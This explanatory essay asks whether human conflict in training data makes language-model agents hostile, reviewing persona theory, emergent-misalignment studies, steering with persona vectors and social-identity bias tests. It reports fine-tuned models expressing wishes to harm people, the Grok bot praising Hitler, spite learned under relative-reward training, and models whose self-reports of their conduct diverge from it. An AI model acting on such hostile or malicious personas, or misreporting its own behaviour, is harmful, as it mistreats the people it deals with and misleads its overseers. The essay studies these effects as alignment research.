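# Does human conflict in training data shape how AI agents treat others?

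## What does it mean for AI agents to take after the people in their training data?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. It learns to do this from a corpus, an enormous collection of writing that developers assemble from books, news, computer code and the open web. People often quarrel in writing, so the corpus includes flame wars, partisan columns and war propaganda as well as recipes and physics lectures.

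Companies now use these models to build agents, which are systems that take actions over several steps, such as posting on a forum, negotiating a price or operating software. Agents deal with people and other agents. Several popular writers have concluded from this that agents will treat others as badly as people treat each other, since people are their role models. The conclusion is hard to test in this form because it combines claims about different stages of a model's training and use.

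### From corpus to agent

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives the opening of a document and predicts the next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable, and repeats this across the corpus. Predicting text this way requires more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, points out that continuing a worked multiplication requires a method for multiplying, and that continuing a web forum discussion requires simulating the people in it, including their goals, personality traits and writing styles. The paper calls a character that a model can simulate in this way a persona.

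A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining. Some developers end this phase with midtraining, which uses a smaller, selected dataset. Base models are awkward to talk to because they may well follow a question with more questions, as exam papers do.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and a character labelled the Assistant, then adjust how the Assistant replies. Marks and colleagues describe this as reinforcing helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies and making inaccurate or harmful ones less likely. Afterwards, the model answers as the Assistant by default. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, including the small experiments researchers run to see how the model changes.

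To make an agent, a developer connects a trained model to tools, such as a browser or a forum account, and runs it in a loop. The model produces text, software carries out any commands in the text, and the results go back to the model as new input. Anything an agent does to others therefore starts as predicted text, which is why one might suspect that the training data affects how agents treat others.

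Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text accurately, whether the text is rude or polite. If an insult came next in a forum thread, training makes that insult more probable in that context, and it does the same for a moderator's patient reply. A base model therefore learns to predict everyone in a quarrel, including the people who tried to stop it. Anyone who predicts that agents will copy people needs to explain which people they will copy and why.

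### The role-model claim in its holders' words

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, the company's lab for speculative projects, made the case to a general audience in his book *Scary Smart* (2021). In an interview with Hugo Rifkind of The Times, Gawdat traced the idea to a room full of robot arms that were learning to pick up toys. After weeks of failure, one arm lifted a yellow ball. The next day all of them could do it, and two days later they could pick up anything. Gawdat decided that the machines were children, only much faster, and that they were observing adults who set a terrible example. As an example, he described a Donald Trump tweet that sets off 30,000 pieces of hate speech, some directed at Trump, some at Trump's enemies, and so on.

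The arms are an odd foundation for the argument, because in Rifkind's account they learned through weeks of failed attempts, with no mention of imitating anyone. Gawdat has a second worry that is easy to mistake for the first. In *Mo Gawdat on the unstoppable growth of artificial intelligence*, which accompanies the book and urges readers to behave better online, Gawdat predicts that AI will think like economists, sales executives, soldiers, politicians and corporations. One example is a bank's system that refuses loans because people of a certain ethnic background tend to have lower credit scores. That system would do harm by pursuing the objective its owner gave it, even if no one in its data had ever been rude.

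In *Why AI today is more toddler than Terminator* (2025), the computer scientist De Kai describes a shift from nature to nurture in AI. Programmers once wrote an AI's rules by hand, which fixed its nature in advance, whereas machine-learning systems pick up their behaviour from examples. Today's AIs, De Kai writes, "learn by copying their elders and peers". The piece comes from the book *Raising AI* (2025), whose preface, published separately as *An Excerpt from Raising AI*, describes people as role models for AIs "who mimic and amplify our own behavior" and tells readers that they are the training data. In practice, according to the South China Morning Post's summary in *AI scientist De Kai offers a new vision for ‘parenting’ AI*, this means people should be conscientious about who they are around their AI "children".

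De Kai's cases, however, are mostly about recommendation systems. A chapter of *Raising AI* describes Caolan Robertson, whom organisations such as the conspiracy outlet InfoWars hired to make videos that YouTube's recommendation system would promote. Robertson found that controversial videos did better than balanced ones. De Kai's explanation is that the system's owners trained it to capture attention, and controversy captures attention. Such a system learns from people's clicks what to show them, but it doesn't write anything that could insult them. The chapter's discussion of language models is about what their fluent summaries leave out. The book makes a good case that human behaviour shapes AI systems, but a much weaker one that language-model agents will be hostile because people are.

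The historian Yuval Noah Harari holds the boldest version of this view. In a June 2025 interview in The Wall Street Journal, *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*, he compares training an AI to raising a child. Children who are told that lying is wrong but then see their parents lie "will copy your behavior, not your instructions". Engineers may likewise try to teach an AI not to lie, but if it sees some of the most powerful humans lying, "the AI will copy the behavior". In terms of training stages, this amounts to a prediction that what a model learns from the human record will outweigh whatever its developers do afterwards to correct it.

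That prediction is worth testing, but the analogy does little to support it. A child can see the difference between a parent's instructions and conduct, whereas a language model receives both as text. The training corpus contains sermons and rulebooks as well as lies. Post-training also looks more like habit and example than instruction, because developers use dialogues and reinforce the replies they want. The comparison with children therefore doesn't show whether the corpus or post-training has the stronger influence.

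Three months before the interview, Harari (2025) described AI in a way that fits badly with the idea that agents copy people. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, he told an audience in Beijing that AI is an alien agent, unpredictable and untrustworthy, with ideas that would not occur to a human being. His example was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with strategies that centuries of human play had missed. The two views are partly compatible, because an agent might make plans no person would think of and still treat others as people do. Harari also allows that children may surprise and even horrify the people who raised them. But only the copying view leads to a prediction about the training data, which is that more hostility in the text produces more hostility in the agent.

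### Two routes to a conflict-prone agent

Researchers who study interactions among AI systems have a similar worry. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which training and selection could give agents undesirable dispositions. The paper uses "disposition" to mean something like a character trait, which can be largely independent of an agent's goal but still affect how the agent pursues it. For example, two agents with the same instruction to buy a used car cheaply might differ in whether they lie to the seller.

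The first route to conflict that Hammond and colleagues describe is training on human data. Models that learn from human writing, or from human ratings of their answers, can show human biases, some of which are bad for negotiation. People tend to assume that one party's gain must be the other's loss, even when a deal could benefit both (psychologists call this the fixed-pie error). They also judge fairness in their own favour and take revenge. But Hammond and colleagues add that some human patterns of thought could make conflict less likely, a point missing from popular versions of the argument. They also note that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish cheats, although vengefulness is a crude way to do it.

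The other route is competition, which requires no human example. Hammond and colleagues think it plausible that evolution favoured aggression, deceit and spite towards outsiders in humans because these traits helped them win contests, and that training could favour the same traits in AI systems for the same reason. The danger is greatest when developers select systems by their performance relative to rivals. Suppose an agent can choose between an action that gives 5 points to itself and 5 to its rival, and one that gives 4 to itself and 1 to its rival. If training rewards the agent's own score, the first action is better. If training rewards the margin over the rival, the second is better, because its margin is 3 rather than 0. Training on the margin will therefore teach the agent to give up one point to reduce its rival's score by four, even if its training data contains only courteous text.

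An agent could become vengeful by copying human text or by learning in competition that spite is rewarded. These routes call for different remedies, because cleaning the text doesn't change a reward that reinforces spite. They are also hard to tell apart. If competition made the humans who wrote the corpus vengeful, an agent that copied them may behave identically to one that learned vengefulness by competing. Separating the two routes takes an experiment that changes the corpus and holds the later training fixed, or changes the later training and holds the corpus fixed.

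Models that all learned from human writing can cooperate at different rates. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) placed populations of Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents in a repeated social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does better if all cooperate. The game ran over several generations, and later agents could inherit strategies that had worked. Claude populations cooperated steadily, at around 80 to 90%. GPT-4 populations began at around 70% and declined, while Gemini populations were the most erratic and frequently fell below 60%.

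Those models are old now, and their rankings carry no information about current ones. The spread is still interesting because Hammond and colleagues report that the models started with similar capabilities, and they observe elsewhere that the training data of large models overlap heavily. If human text alone determined how agents treat each other, three such models should have behaved more alike. Post-training is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the experiment cannot confirm that because it did not vary any model's training.

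### Three links, and why each needs its own evidence

The role-model claim, applied to hostility, is a chain with three links:

1. The model learns a hostile attitude from text about human conflict.
2. The attitude remains in the deployed assistant by default.
3. The attitude shows in what the agent does to others.

We deliberately limit the question to text about human conflict. Training data also contains stories in which machines turn on their makers, and these may influence agents too, but an agent that took after a fictional robot would not be taking after the way people treat one another.

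"Attitude" also needs defining. Political scientists distinguish disagreement over policy from affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust between political camps. Either can exist without the other. Two neighbours can vote for opposite parties and still mind each other's children, for example. The role-model claim is mainly about contempt for people on the other side, and a model's leaning left or right on taxation is not by itself evidence of that.

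Suppose cyclists and drivers are arguing on a town's forum about a proposed cycle lane, and by the fortieth post the cyclists are calling the drivers murderers and the drivers are calling the cyclists parasites. Someone pastes the thread into a model and asks for the next post, and the model writes a fluent, nasty insult. This shows that the model can depict the quarrel, as a competent novelist could, and a model without that ability would be bad at detecting abuse. It doesn't establish even the first link, because an insult was the natural way to continue that thread. Better evidence would be a base model that disparages cyclists after neutral text, and does so more after training on a corpus with more anti-cyclist writing.

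Now suppose someone asks the finished assistant for a plain summary of the thread, and the assistant calls the cyclists parasites in its own voice. If it does this repeatedly across many threads, it has a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way without being asked to. Hammond and colleagues remark that an agent can hardly be disposed to deceive before it is able to. Having the ability does not show that an agent has the disposition.

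Finally, suppose an agent with a moderator's account deletes the cyclists' rude posts but leaves equally rude ones from the drivers. If its notices are courteous, checking its language would not reveal the problem. Another agent might write sneering summaries but moderate fairly. To find out whether an agent favors one side, a tester would have to swap the two camps, keep the wording of the posts the same, and count how many posts the agent deletes from each camp.

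Post-training comes between the first link and the second, and its purpose is to change how the model responds by default. It might remove an attitude the model learned from the corpus, or it might only hide the attitude in ordinary conversation, so that it surfaces in situations the training dialogues never covered. It could also introduce a new attitude, because human raters have biases too. Hostility in an assistant is therefore weak evidence about the corpus, and hostility in a base model is weak evidence about how the assistant built from it will behave. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that it was still largely unknown whether the effects of different training data and methods persist after fine-tuning.

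Getting from the second link to the third is no easier, because a model's description of its behaviour can differ greatly from what it does. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares the two for 14 models, each of which answered multiple-choice questions about its own habits ten times. When asked how they present corrections of their own mistakes, the models chose explicit admission in 96.4% of their answers, but when they worked on everyday tasks, its average frequency was 22.9%. Part of that gap could be an artefact of the instructions, which asked for typical behaviour. A model that explicitly admits its mistakes 40% of the time, more often than it does anything else, would be right to give that answer every time. But explicit admission was the top answer, or tied for the top, for all 14 models, and it was the most common observed behaviour for only one of them.

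The mismatch isn't limited to admitting mistakes. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that models' stated values and their self-descriptions on broad personality questionnaires don't match their behaviour. Stated intentions about a specific task match better, but only within the same session and only for behaviour under the model's voluntary control. The paper suggests that a model may compute its self-reports and its behaviour from different internal representations, so changing one doesn't change the other. The paper is about risk-taking, and hostility might be different. If the suggestion also holds for hostility, post-training could teach an assistant to speak kindly of both camps in the cycle-lane thread without changing what it deletes.

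An agent's biased behavior also doesn't prove that it took after the people in its training data. An agent that deletes one camp's posts may be following a biased instruction from its operator, or may have learned in training that siding with the larger camp brings fewer complaints. To blame the quarrels in its corpus, someone would need to show that an agent trained in the same way on a calmer corpus would have left the posts alone.

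## How could text about conflict become a tendency to behave that way?

A base model learns to predict everyone in a quarrel, so whenever it continues one, something has to determine whose line comes next. Researchers often describe this as a weighted average over personas:

P(next | context) = Σ P(persona | context) × P(next | persona, context)

"Context" is the text the model has received so far, and "next" is any possible continuation. For each persona, the formula multiplies the probability that such a person is writing by the probability that this person would continue in that way. The Σ adds up the results over all personas. Nobody programs these steps into a model. The formula describes how an ideal predictor would handle text by many different authors, and it takes experiments to find out how closely real models resemble one.

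### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a corpus consists of forum posts, each by a single author, and that 70% of the authors are civil, 20% are partisans and 10% are moderators. Hostile lines make up 60% of what partisans write and 5% of what everyone else writes, since civil people sometimes lose their temper and moderators sometimes quote the insults they remove.

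With no preceding text, the model predicts a hostile line with probability 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16. Partisans contribute 0.12 of that, so they write three quarters of all hostile lines.

When a post opens with a hostile line, the probability that its author is a partisan rises from 20% to 75%. The probability that the next line is also hostile becomes 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.05, or about 46%. These probabilities rise because the model has read one more line, without any change to the model itself.

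The same arithmetic gives the hostile rates for two other mixtures:

| Mixture of authors | With no context | After one hostile line |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus: 70% civil, 20% partisan, 10% moderators | 16% | 46% |
| More partisan corpus: 50% civil, 40% partisan, 10% moderators | 27% | 54% |
| After post-training: 4% civil, 1% partisan, 95% moderators | 6% | 11% |

The corpus clearly matters, because doubling the partisans' share raises the unprompted rate by 11 points. But a single hostile line raises the rate by 30 points in the model trained on the original corpus. With that line present, the two models' rates differ by only 8 points, so a tester who showed both models only hostile threads could easily miss the effect of the training data.

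The bottom row treats post-training as changing the weights on the personas but not how each persona writes. This lowers the hostile rate more than any realistic cleaning of the corpus would, but the model can still write as the partisan. Partisans are 12 times as likely as other authors to write a hostile line (60% against 5%), so each hostile line multiplies the odds that the author is a partisan by 12. Those odds start at 1 to 99. After two hostile lines they are 144 to 99, and the hostile rate is 38%. After three, the rate is 57%, close to the partisan's own 60%. An assistant could therefore be courteous in nearly every ordinary conversation and still become hostile in a long, hostile one.

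The example leaves out a lot, including that post-training can change how each persona writes as well as how much weight it gets. It also assumes that one author wrote all the lines. A hostile line from the other party to a conversation is much weaker evidence about the Assistant, because civil people receive insults too.

### Evidence that models infer who is writing

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested the idea on a tiny artificial encyclopedia. One group of its authors believed a set of statements A, another believed a set B, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article had one author, whose group was not stated. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 articles and then had it write new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything,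 close to the equal thirds in the training corpus. By the fifth statement of an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's group from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy.

Andreas could also control which author the model imitated. When he set the model's starting state to the average state for A articles, 89% of the statements it produced were A statements. He concludes that it makes no sense to ask what such a model believes as a whole, since the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates. The same would apply to hostility, so a base model trained on a feud would take a side only when the context led it to imitate someone on that side.

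Real text gives a similar result in a simple case. Andreas describes work by Radford and colleagues (2017), who trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit inside the model tracked whether a reviewer was pleased or annoyed, and it predicted whether ratings were positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Setting the unit to an extreme value made the model write glowing or scathing reviews. The model had learned a human attitude from text alone, though a shopper's annoyance is very different from partisanship.

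In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished assistant, whether it would make various statements. Before each question they placed up to 128 other questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or a Machiavellian schemer. As the number of these examples grew, the probability of another in-character answer changed slowly at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. One expects this pattern when evidence accumulates for a persona that began with a low weight.

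A formula based on that idea predicted the model's answers with an average correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it. However, the researchers had fitted the formula to the same model's behaviour under similar conditions, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have calculated the answers from the corpus. To fit the data, the formula also had to count each additional example for less than the one before. The worked example gives every hostile line equal weight, so it exaggerates how fast a real assistant would turn hostile.

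Nobody knows how much weight a real pretrained model gives each persona before it reads any context. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers can therefore watch the model's estimate move as the context grows but cannot check it against the right answer. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model with an ordinary prompt gave very low probabilities to the opening words of a text in another character's voice. Over several dozen tokens (words or parts of words), the probabilities rose towards those from a model that had known the character from the start. The paper interprets this as a change in the weights on personas, but calls that interpretation speculative.

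A public failure in July 2025 may have involved the same process. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts that xAI's @grok bot on the social network X praised Hitler when users baited it, then called him a genocidal monster when they followed up. The pro-Hitler posts drew the most attention, and the bot could read users' posts about them. It said it would rather be called MechaHitler than an antisemitic alternative. That reply spread, and the bot soon used the name in other conversations. The Grok chatbot on xAI's own website didn't change in this way.

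Understanding AI suggests that the bot's notoriety kept pushing it towards a more toxic persona. That fits the formula well, but the comparison with the website doesn't isolate the effect of notoriety. xAI blamed an update that told the X bot, among other things, not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and the website's version may never have received those instructions.

### The persona selection model

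The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues published in February 2026, extends this picture to post-training. They credit the underlying idea to several earlier writers, including Andreas, the pseudonymous author janus, and Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds. In 2022, janus described a language model as a simulator that can run many different characters. Shanahan and colleagues added in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is more like an improvising performer than an actor with a script, because it never commits to one character in advance.

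They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A chatbot without hidden notes doesn't pick an object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks for the object, then has the chatbot regenerate its reply, it may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. A chatbot's character is likewise not fixed at the start, and each exchange rules out some possibilities.

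Shanahan and colleagues argue that threats coaxed out of a chatbot do not reveal the model's true voice, because the base model has none. It learned from text that covers all human behaviour, good and bad, so it can play disagreeable characters, but there is no agent behind them pursuing its own purposes. Learning that an agent was playing a role does little for someone it has threatened, and Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between role play and real intent matters less once a chatbot can send email.

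Marks and colleagues formally describe post-training as updating a distribution over personas that the model learned in pretraining. This distribution includes various hypotheses about the Assistant, which might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example is evidence about which hypothesis is right. If developers train the model to give reply y to message x, the hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so later context can shift it again. To predict how training on a reply will generalise, one should therefore ask what sort of character would have given it.

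#### Learning from statements about a character

Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when they told it to respond as Pangolin. Marks and colleagues interpret this as showing that descriptions of a character, like demonstrations, give the model evidence about that character.

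Text can change behaviour this way without giving the model an example to copy, but it depends on the text being about the character the model plays. A thread in which drivers insult cyclists isn't about AI assistants, so it could affect the Assistant only if the model treated the Assistant as the kind of person who joins such threads. Stories about AI characters could affect it much more directly.

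#### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with replies that contained security holes. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the persona selection model, someone who slips security holes into another person's code is more likely than average to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic, so the training made GPT-4o more likely to act like characters with those traits in other conversations too.

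A reader in the online discussion of Marks and colleagues' paper objected that this explanation would also have fit the opposite result. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so if the fine-tuned model had stayed pleasant, someone could have said it had correctly inferred that the programmer was incompetent. The reader wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

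The authors' side replied that the code looked worse than ordinary carelessness. By one estimate, about a sixth of the examples inserted, unprompted, a command that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. They also pointed out that the claim is only that malicious behaviour became more common after fine-tuning, which doesn't require malice to become the most likely explanation. In the worked example, one hostile line after post-training almost doubles the hostile rate, even though a partisan author remains improbable. I think this answers the objection about the arithmetic, but the request for predictions in advance is fair, because it is easy to find a character who fits a result that is already known.

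#### The "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked inside GPT-4o for the characters that this explanation requires. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. They compared the model before and after training on bad advice, selected the 1,000 features (out of 2.1 million) whose activity had increased most, and artificially turned each one up, a technique called steering. Turning up the feature with the strongest effect made the original model give malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Turning it down in the misaligned models made them behave better.

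The researchers interpreted the feature by finding the pretraining-style documents that activated it most. These were mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Another of the ten most influential features responded to conflict in fan fiction, and several responded to sarcasm. So a pattern that is active when the model processes a villain's lines also helps produce an assistant that behaves like a villain, as one would expect if the Assistant draws on characters from the training data.

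Reward training had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers, it became broadly misaligned and sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, but the researchers suggest it was enough because the model already had a suitable character to draw on.

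#### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in a model's internal activity for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They call these persona vectors. The method is fairly simple. Prompt a model to be evil and record the average of its internal activity while it answers, do the same with a prompt for the opposite trait, and subtract:

persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

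Adding a multiple of the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues report that prompts, examples in the context and training data all move a model along these directions, which suggests that prompting a model into a character and training it into one have something in common. The evil vector breaks down into smaller features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, each of which responds to matching text in pretraining data.

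*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when such directions form in OLMo-3, a model whose developers have published snapshots from throughout pretraining. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers described a man named Alex who means to do harm and had the model continue a story in which he finds a neighbour's wallet. Usable vectors existed after 0.22% of pretraining and may have existed earlier, since the method only works once a model can write coherently. The traits included impoliteness, defined as a rude or hostile tone. Vectors from the base model could still make the finished assistant ruder or more evil.

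Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training brings out existing characters rather than building them from scratch. But steering forces a trait onto a model from outside. The experiment shows that the finished assistant can still express hostility through a pattern it learned in pretraining, not that it is hostile when nobody steers it.

These studies are good evidence that models learn characters from their corpora and that later training can make the Assistant resemble the bad ones. They are weaker evidence for the role-model claim, because both experiments that made an assistant malicious did so by training it on harmful replies. None of the studies added human quarrels to a corpus and then measured how the assistant treated people.

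### Why depicting conflict differs from endorsing it

Text about conflict contains much more than hostility. A corpus with war propaganda also has histories that condemn the war, memoirs by soldiers who regret their part in it, and records of the negotiations that ended it. In forum arguments, some people apologise and others tell both sides to calm down. A model trained on a book about a massacre learns something about murderers, but it learns to predict the text by imitating the book's author, who may well be a historian horrified by the killings.

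The amount of text about conflict is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Doubling the posts in the worked example would not change any figure in the table if the proportions of authors stayed the same. Adding the same posts to a corpus of recipes would make the whole corpus more hostile, but a good predictor would still predict hostility mostly in contexts that look like quarrels. If the extra threads had unusually active moderators, the rate of hostility in quarrels would fall.

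Context also changes what an act implies about the person who performs it. Marks and colleagues point out that a child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, a model trained on the same insecure code doesn't become broadly misaligned if the user messages in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, because writing it is then evidence of following instructions rather than of malice. By the same reasoning, training an assistant to write a convincing bigot for a novelist who has asked for one shouldn't make the assistant bigoted.

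*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) came closer to testing whether human text about nasty people makes a model behave that way. The researchers first found features that produced misaligned answers in four open-weight models. Turning up one of these features in Gemma 3 made 62% of the model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated such features. The top documents were about villains, domination and coercion, or had a mocking tone. Many were fan pages about fictional characters, and many others were blogs and opinion pieces on political or morally loaded subjects.

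Fine-tuning on such text mostly made the models incoherent, which suggests that exposure to it is not enough to make them misaligned. The researchers selected up to 1,000 of the documents, had a model write a user message to go with each, and trained the assistants to reply with the lightly cleaned document. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, in a version of Gemma 3 that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini write new pairs of requests and replies, using the documents only as inspiration. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time and incoherent answers less than 10% of the time. Training on pairs inspired by random documents led to misaligned answers 3.96% of the time.

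So the subject matter had some effect, but only after a model had turned it into assistant-style replies. Vetter and colleagues cannot tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing was responsible. They suggest that such replies may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role without teaching the model anything new. Another possibility is that a fan page about a tyrant only describes the tyrant, even when it is used as the Assistant's answer, while a reply written for that role can have the Assistant recommend tyranny.

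Wang and colleagues also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Both results count against the simplest version of the role-model claim, in which exposure is enough. They don't settle whether pretraining on a corpus in which contempt is common could shape a model's behavior, because that is very different from a short round of fine-tuning on 1,000 documents. Vetter and colleagues say the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining, but they lacked the resources to run it.

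### Spite, sadism and punitiveness

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, considers some hostile traits much worse than others. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* singles out spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. A powerful system that was indifferent to people could be disastrous, but one that wanted to hurt them might be worse still. The organisation's earlier experiments focused on suffering caused by conflict between agents, but it now also studies motives for causing suffering when there is no conflict.

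The agenda loosely defines a persona as a collection of correlated tendencies. If vengeful people in the corpus also tend to be cruel, a model may learn the two traits together, and training that reinforces one could bring out the other in situations the training never covered. Hammond and colleagues point out that cooperation often depends on a willingness to punish cheats, so a developer might train an agent to retaliate against cheats to get others to cooperate with it. Whether the agent becomes firm but fair or vindictive could depend on which punishers appear in the model's training data and which of them the developer's examples resemble.

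This is a reason to do research, not yet a finding. The Center on Long-Term Risk presents personas as a useful way to think about how models generalise, but its agenda reports no experiment in which punishing cheats made an agent sadistic.

### What personas might not explain

Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona accounts for. At one end of the range they describe, the model runs the character as an operating system runs a program, and has no aims of its own. At the other end, the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that chooses among personas to pursue a goal that none of them has.

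Their example of the intermediate case is a model that developers train to keep users engaged. It could learn to switch to whichever persona holds a user's attention, even if none of the personas cares about attention. If picking fights held users' attention, the model would start adopting partisan personas. Both the corpus and the reward would be responsible, because the model would have learned how partisans write from the corpus and then been rewarded for writing that way.

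One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments suggests that post-training does more than adjust a character. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user promises to flip a coin. In one version, heads meant that the model would get a probability exercise, and tails meant that it would have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the base model usually gave each outcome about 50%. A preference trained into the Assistant had therefore affected how the model wrote the user's words. The preference may have spread to other characters, or it may belong to the model more generally.

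A more radical objection is that the important goals come from reward training and owe little to any character. Game-playing systems have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without learning from human games, so purposeful behaviour doesn't require a human example to imitate. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* applies this to future systems, using the example of a robot trying to make coffee with a baby in its way. A friendly persona can make the model less likely to think of kicking the baby, and can make it reject that plan if it does come up. But heavy reward training also changes which plans the model considers and how it ranks them. The essay argues that a system trained far beyond human ability would have to extrapolate, because its training data contains no example of a kind superintelligence.

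A reader commenting on Marks and colleagues' paper described a more gradual version, taken from AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop. There, the Assistant keeps its identity, but training on long tasks slowly distorts it. The meaning of "honest", for instance, shifts until honesty no longer interferes with finishing the job. The meaning of "fair" could shift similarly in an agent that developers reward for beating its rivals, so that competition makes an initially decent character hostile.

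The strength of these objections depends on how much reward training a system gets. Marks and colleagues expect that very large amounts could produce goals that belong to no persona, but in February 2026 they wrote that the growth of post-training during 2025 hadn't made their persona account noticeably less accurate. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the account fits training on instructions better than training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, which agents increasingly receive.

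The accounts make somewhat different predictions about a hostile agent. If the agent has taken on a partisan's character, its hostility should come with a partisan's other habits, such as sarcasm and contempt, and should appear in situations its training never rewarded. If it learned that hostility is rewarded, it should be most hostile in the situations where training rewarded it, and might show no contempt. Checking these predictions would not be decisive, because Wang and colleagues' reward training also produced a "bad boy" persona.

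## Do models pick up partisanship and hostility between groups from their corpora?

The first step in the role-model claim is that a model learns a hostile attitude from text about human conflict. The cleanest test would be to train two base models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how much hostility they contain. Training a large model takes months and costs millions of dollars, so most researchers instead compare existing models with the kind of text those models learned from, or train a small model a little further on partisan writing.

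### "We are" and "They are"

People tend to favour their own group and distrust others, even when the groups are arbitrary. In some psychology experiments, people discriminated between groups based only on a preference for Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested whether text written by language models shows the same bias.

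The researchers collected 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are" from each model, after removing very short sentences and near-repeats. They did not specify in the prompt who "we" or "they" were. A separate classifier then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. A model shows ingroup solidarity if its "we" sentences are positive more often than its "they" sentences, and outgroup hostility if its "they" sentences are negative more often than its "we" sentences.

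The study covers 77 models. Fifty-six of them, mostly base models, could continue the words "We are" or "They are" without any other context. Of those, 52 showed ingroup solidarity and 50 showed outgroup hostility. Chat models tend to repeat themselves when the prompt is that short, so the researchers gave them a random sentence from the web as context. Those models generally scored lower on both measures.

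For a human baseline, Hu and colleagues took "We are" and "They are" sentences from four web corpora commonly used for pretraining, and analysed them in the same way. A "they" sentence was 70% more likely than a "we" sentence to be negative in the human text, and 115% more likely for the 56 models.

These percentages compare odds, meaning the number of negative sentences divided by the number of all others, so they make the gap sound wider than it is. If 20% of a model's "we" sentences are negative, the odds are one to four. Odds 115% higher than that mean about 35% of its "they" sentences are negative, which is less than double. The last column of this table shows the same conversion for each group of sentences, always starting from a hypothetical 20%.

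| Who wrote the sentences | Odds ratio for positive "we" | Odds ratio for negative "they" | Negative "they" sentences, if 20% of "we" sentences are negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in four web corpora | 1.68 | 1.70 | 30% |
| 56 models | 1.93 | 2.15 | 35% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models, as released | 1.86 | 1.83 | 31% |
| The same models after training on partisan tweets | 4.61 | 6.50 | 62% |
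| Chatbots, in real conversations | 1.80 | 1.57 | 28% |
| Users, in the same conversations | 1.86 | 2.58 | 39% |

On this measure, most models resemble web text. Outgroup hostility was statistically indistinguishable from the human average in 42 models, and ingroup solidarity was in 44. Nine models were so hostile to outgroups that the researchers plotted them separately, and these nine may be why the models' average hostility was higher than the human average. Larger models were very slightly more hostile than smaller ones from the same family, but showed no more solidarity.

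The resemblance is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about cause. The researchers compared the models with a pooled human average, and all four corpora had a similar bias. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a more biased corpus produces a more biased model.

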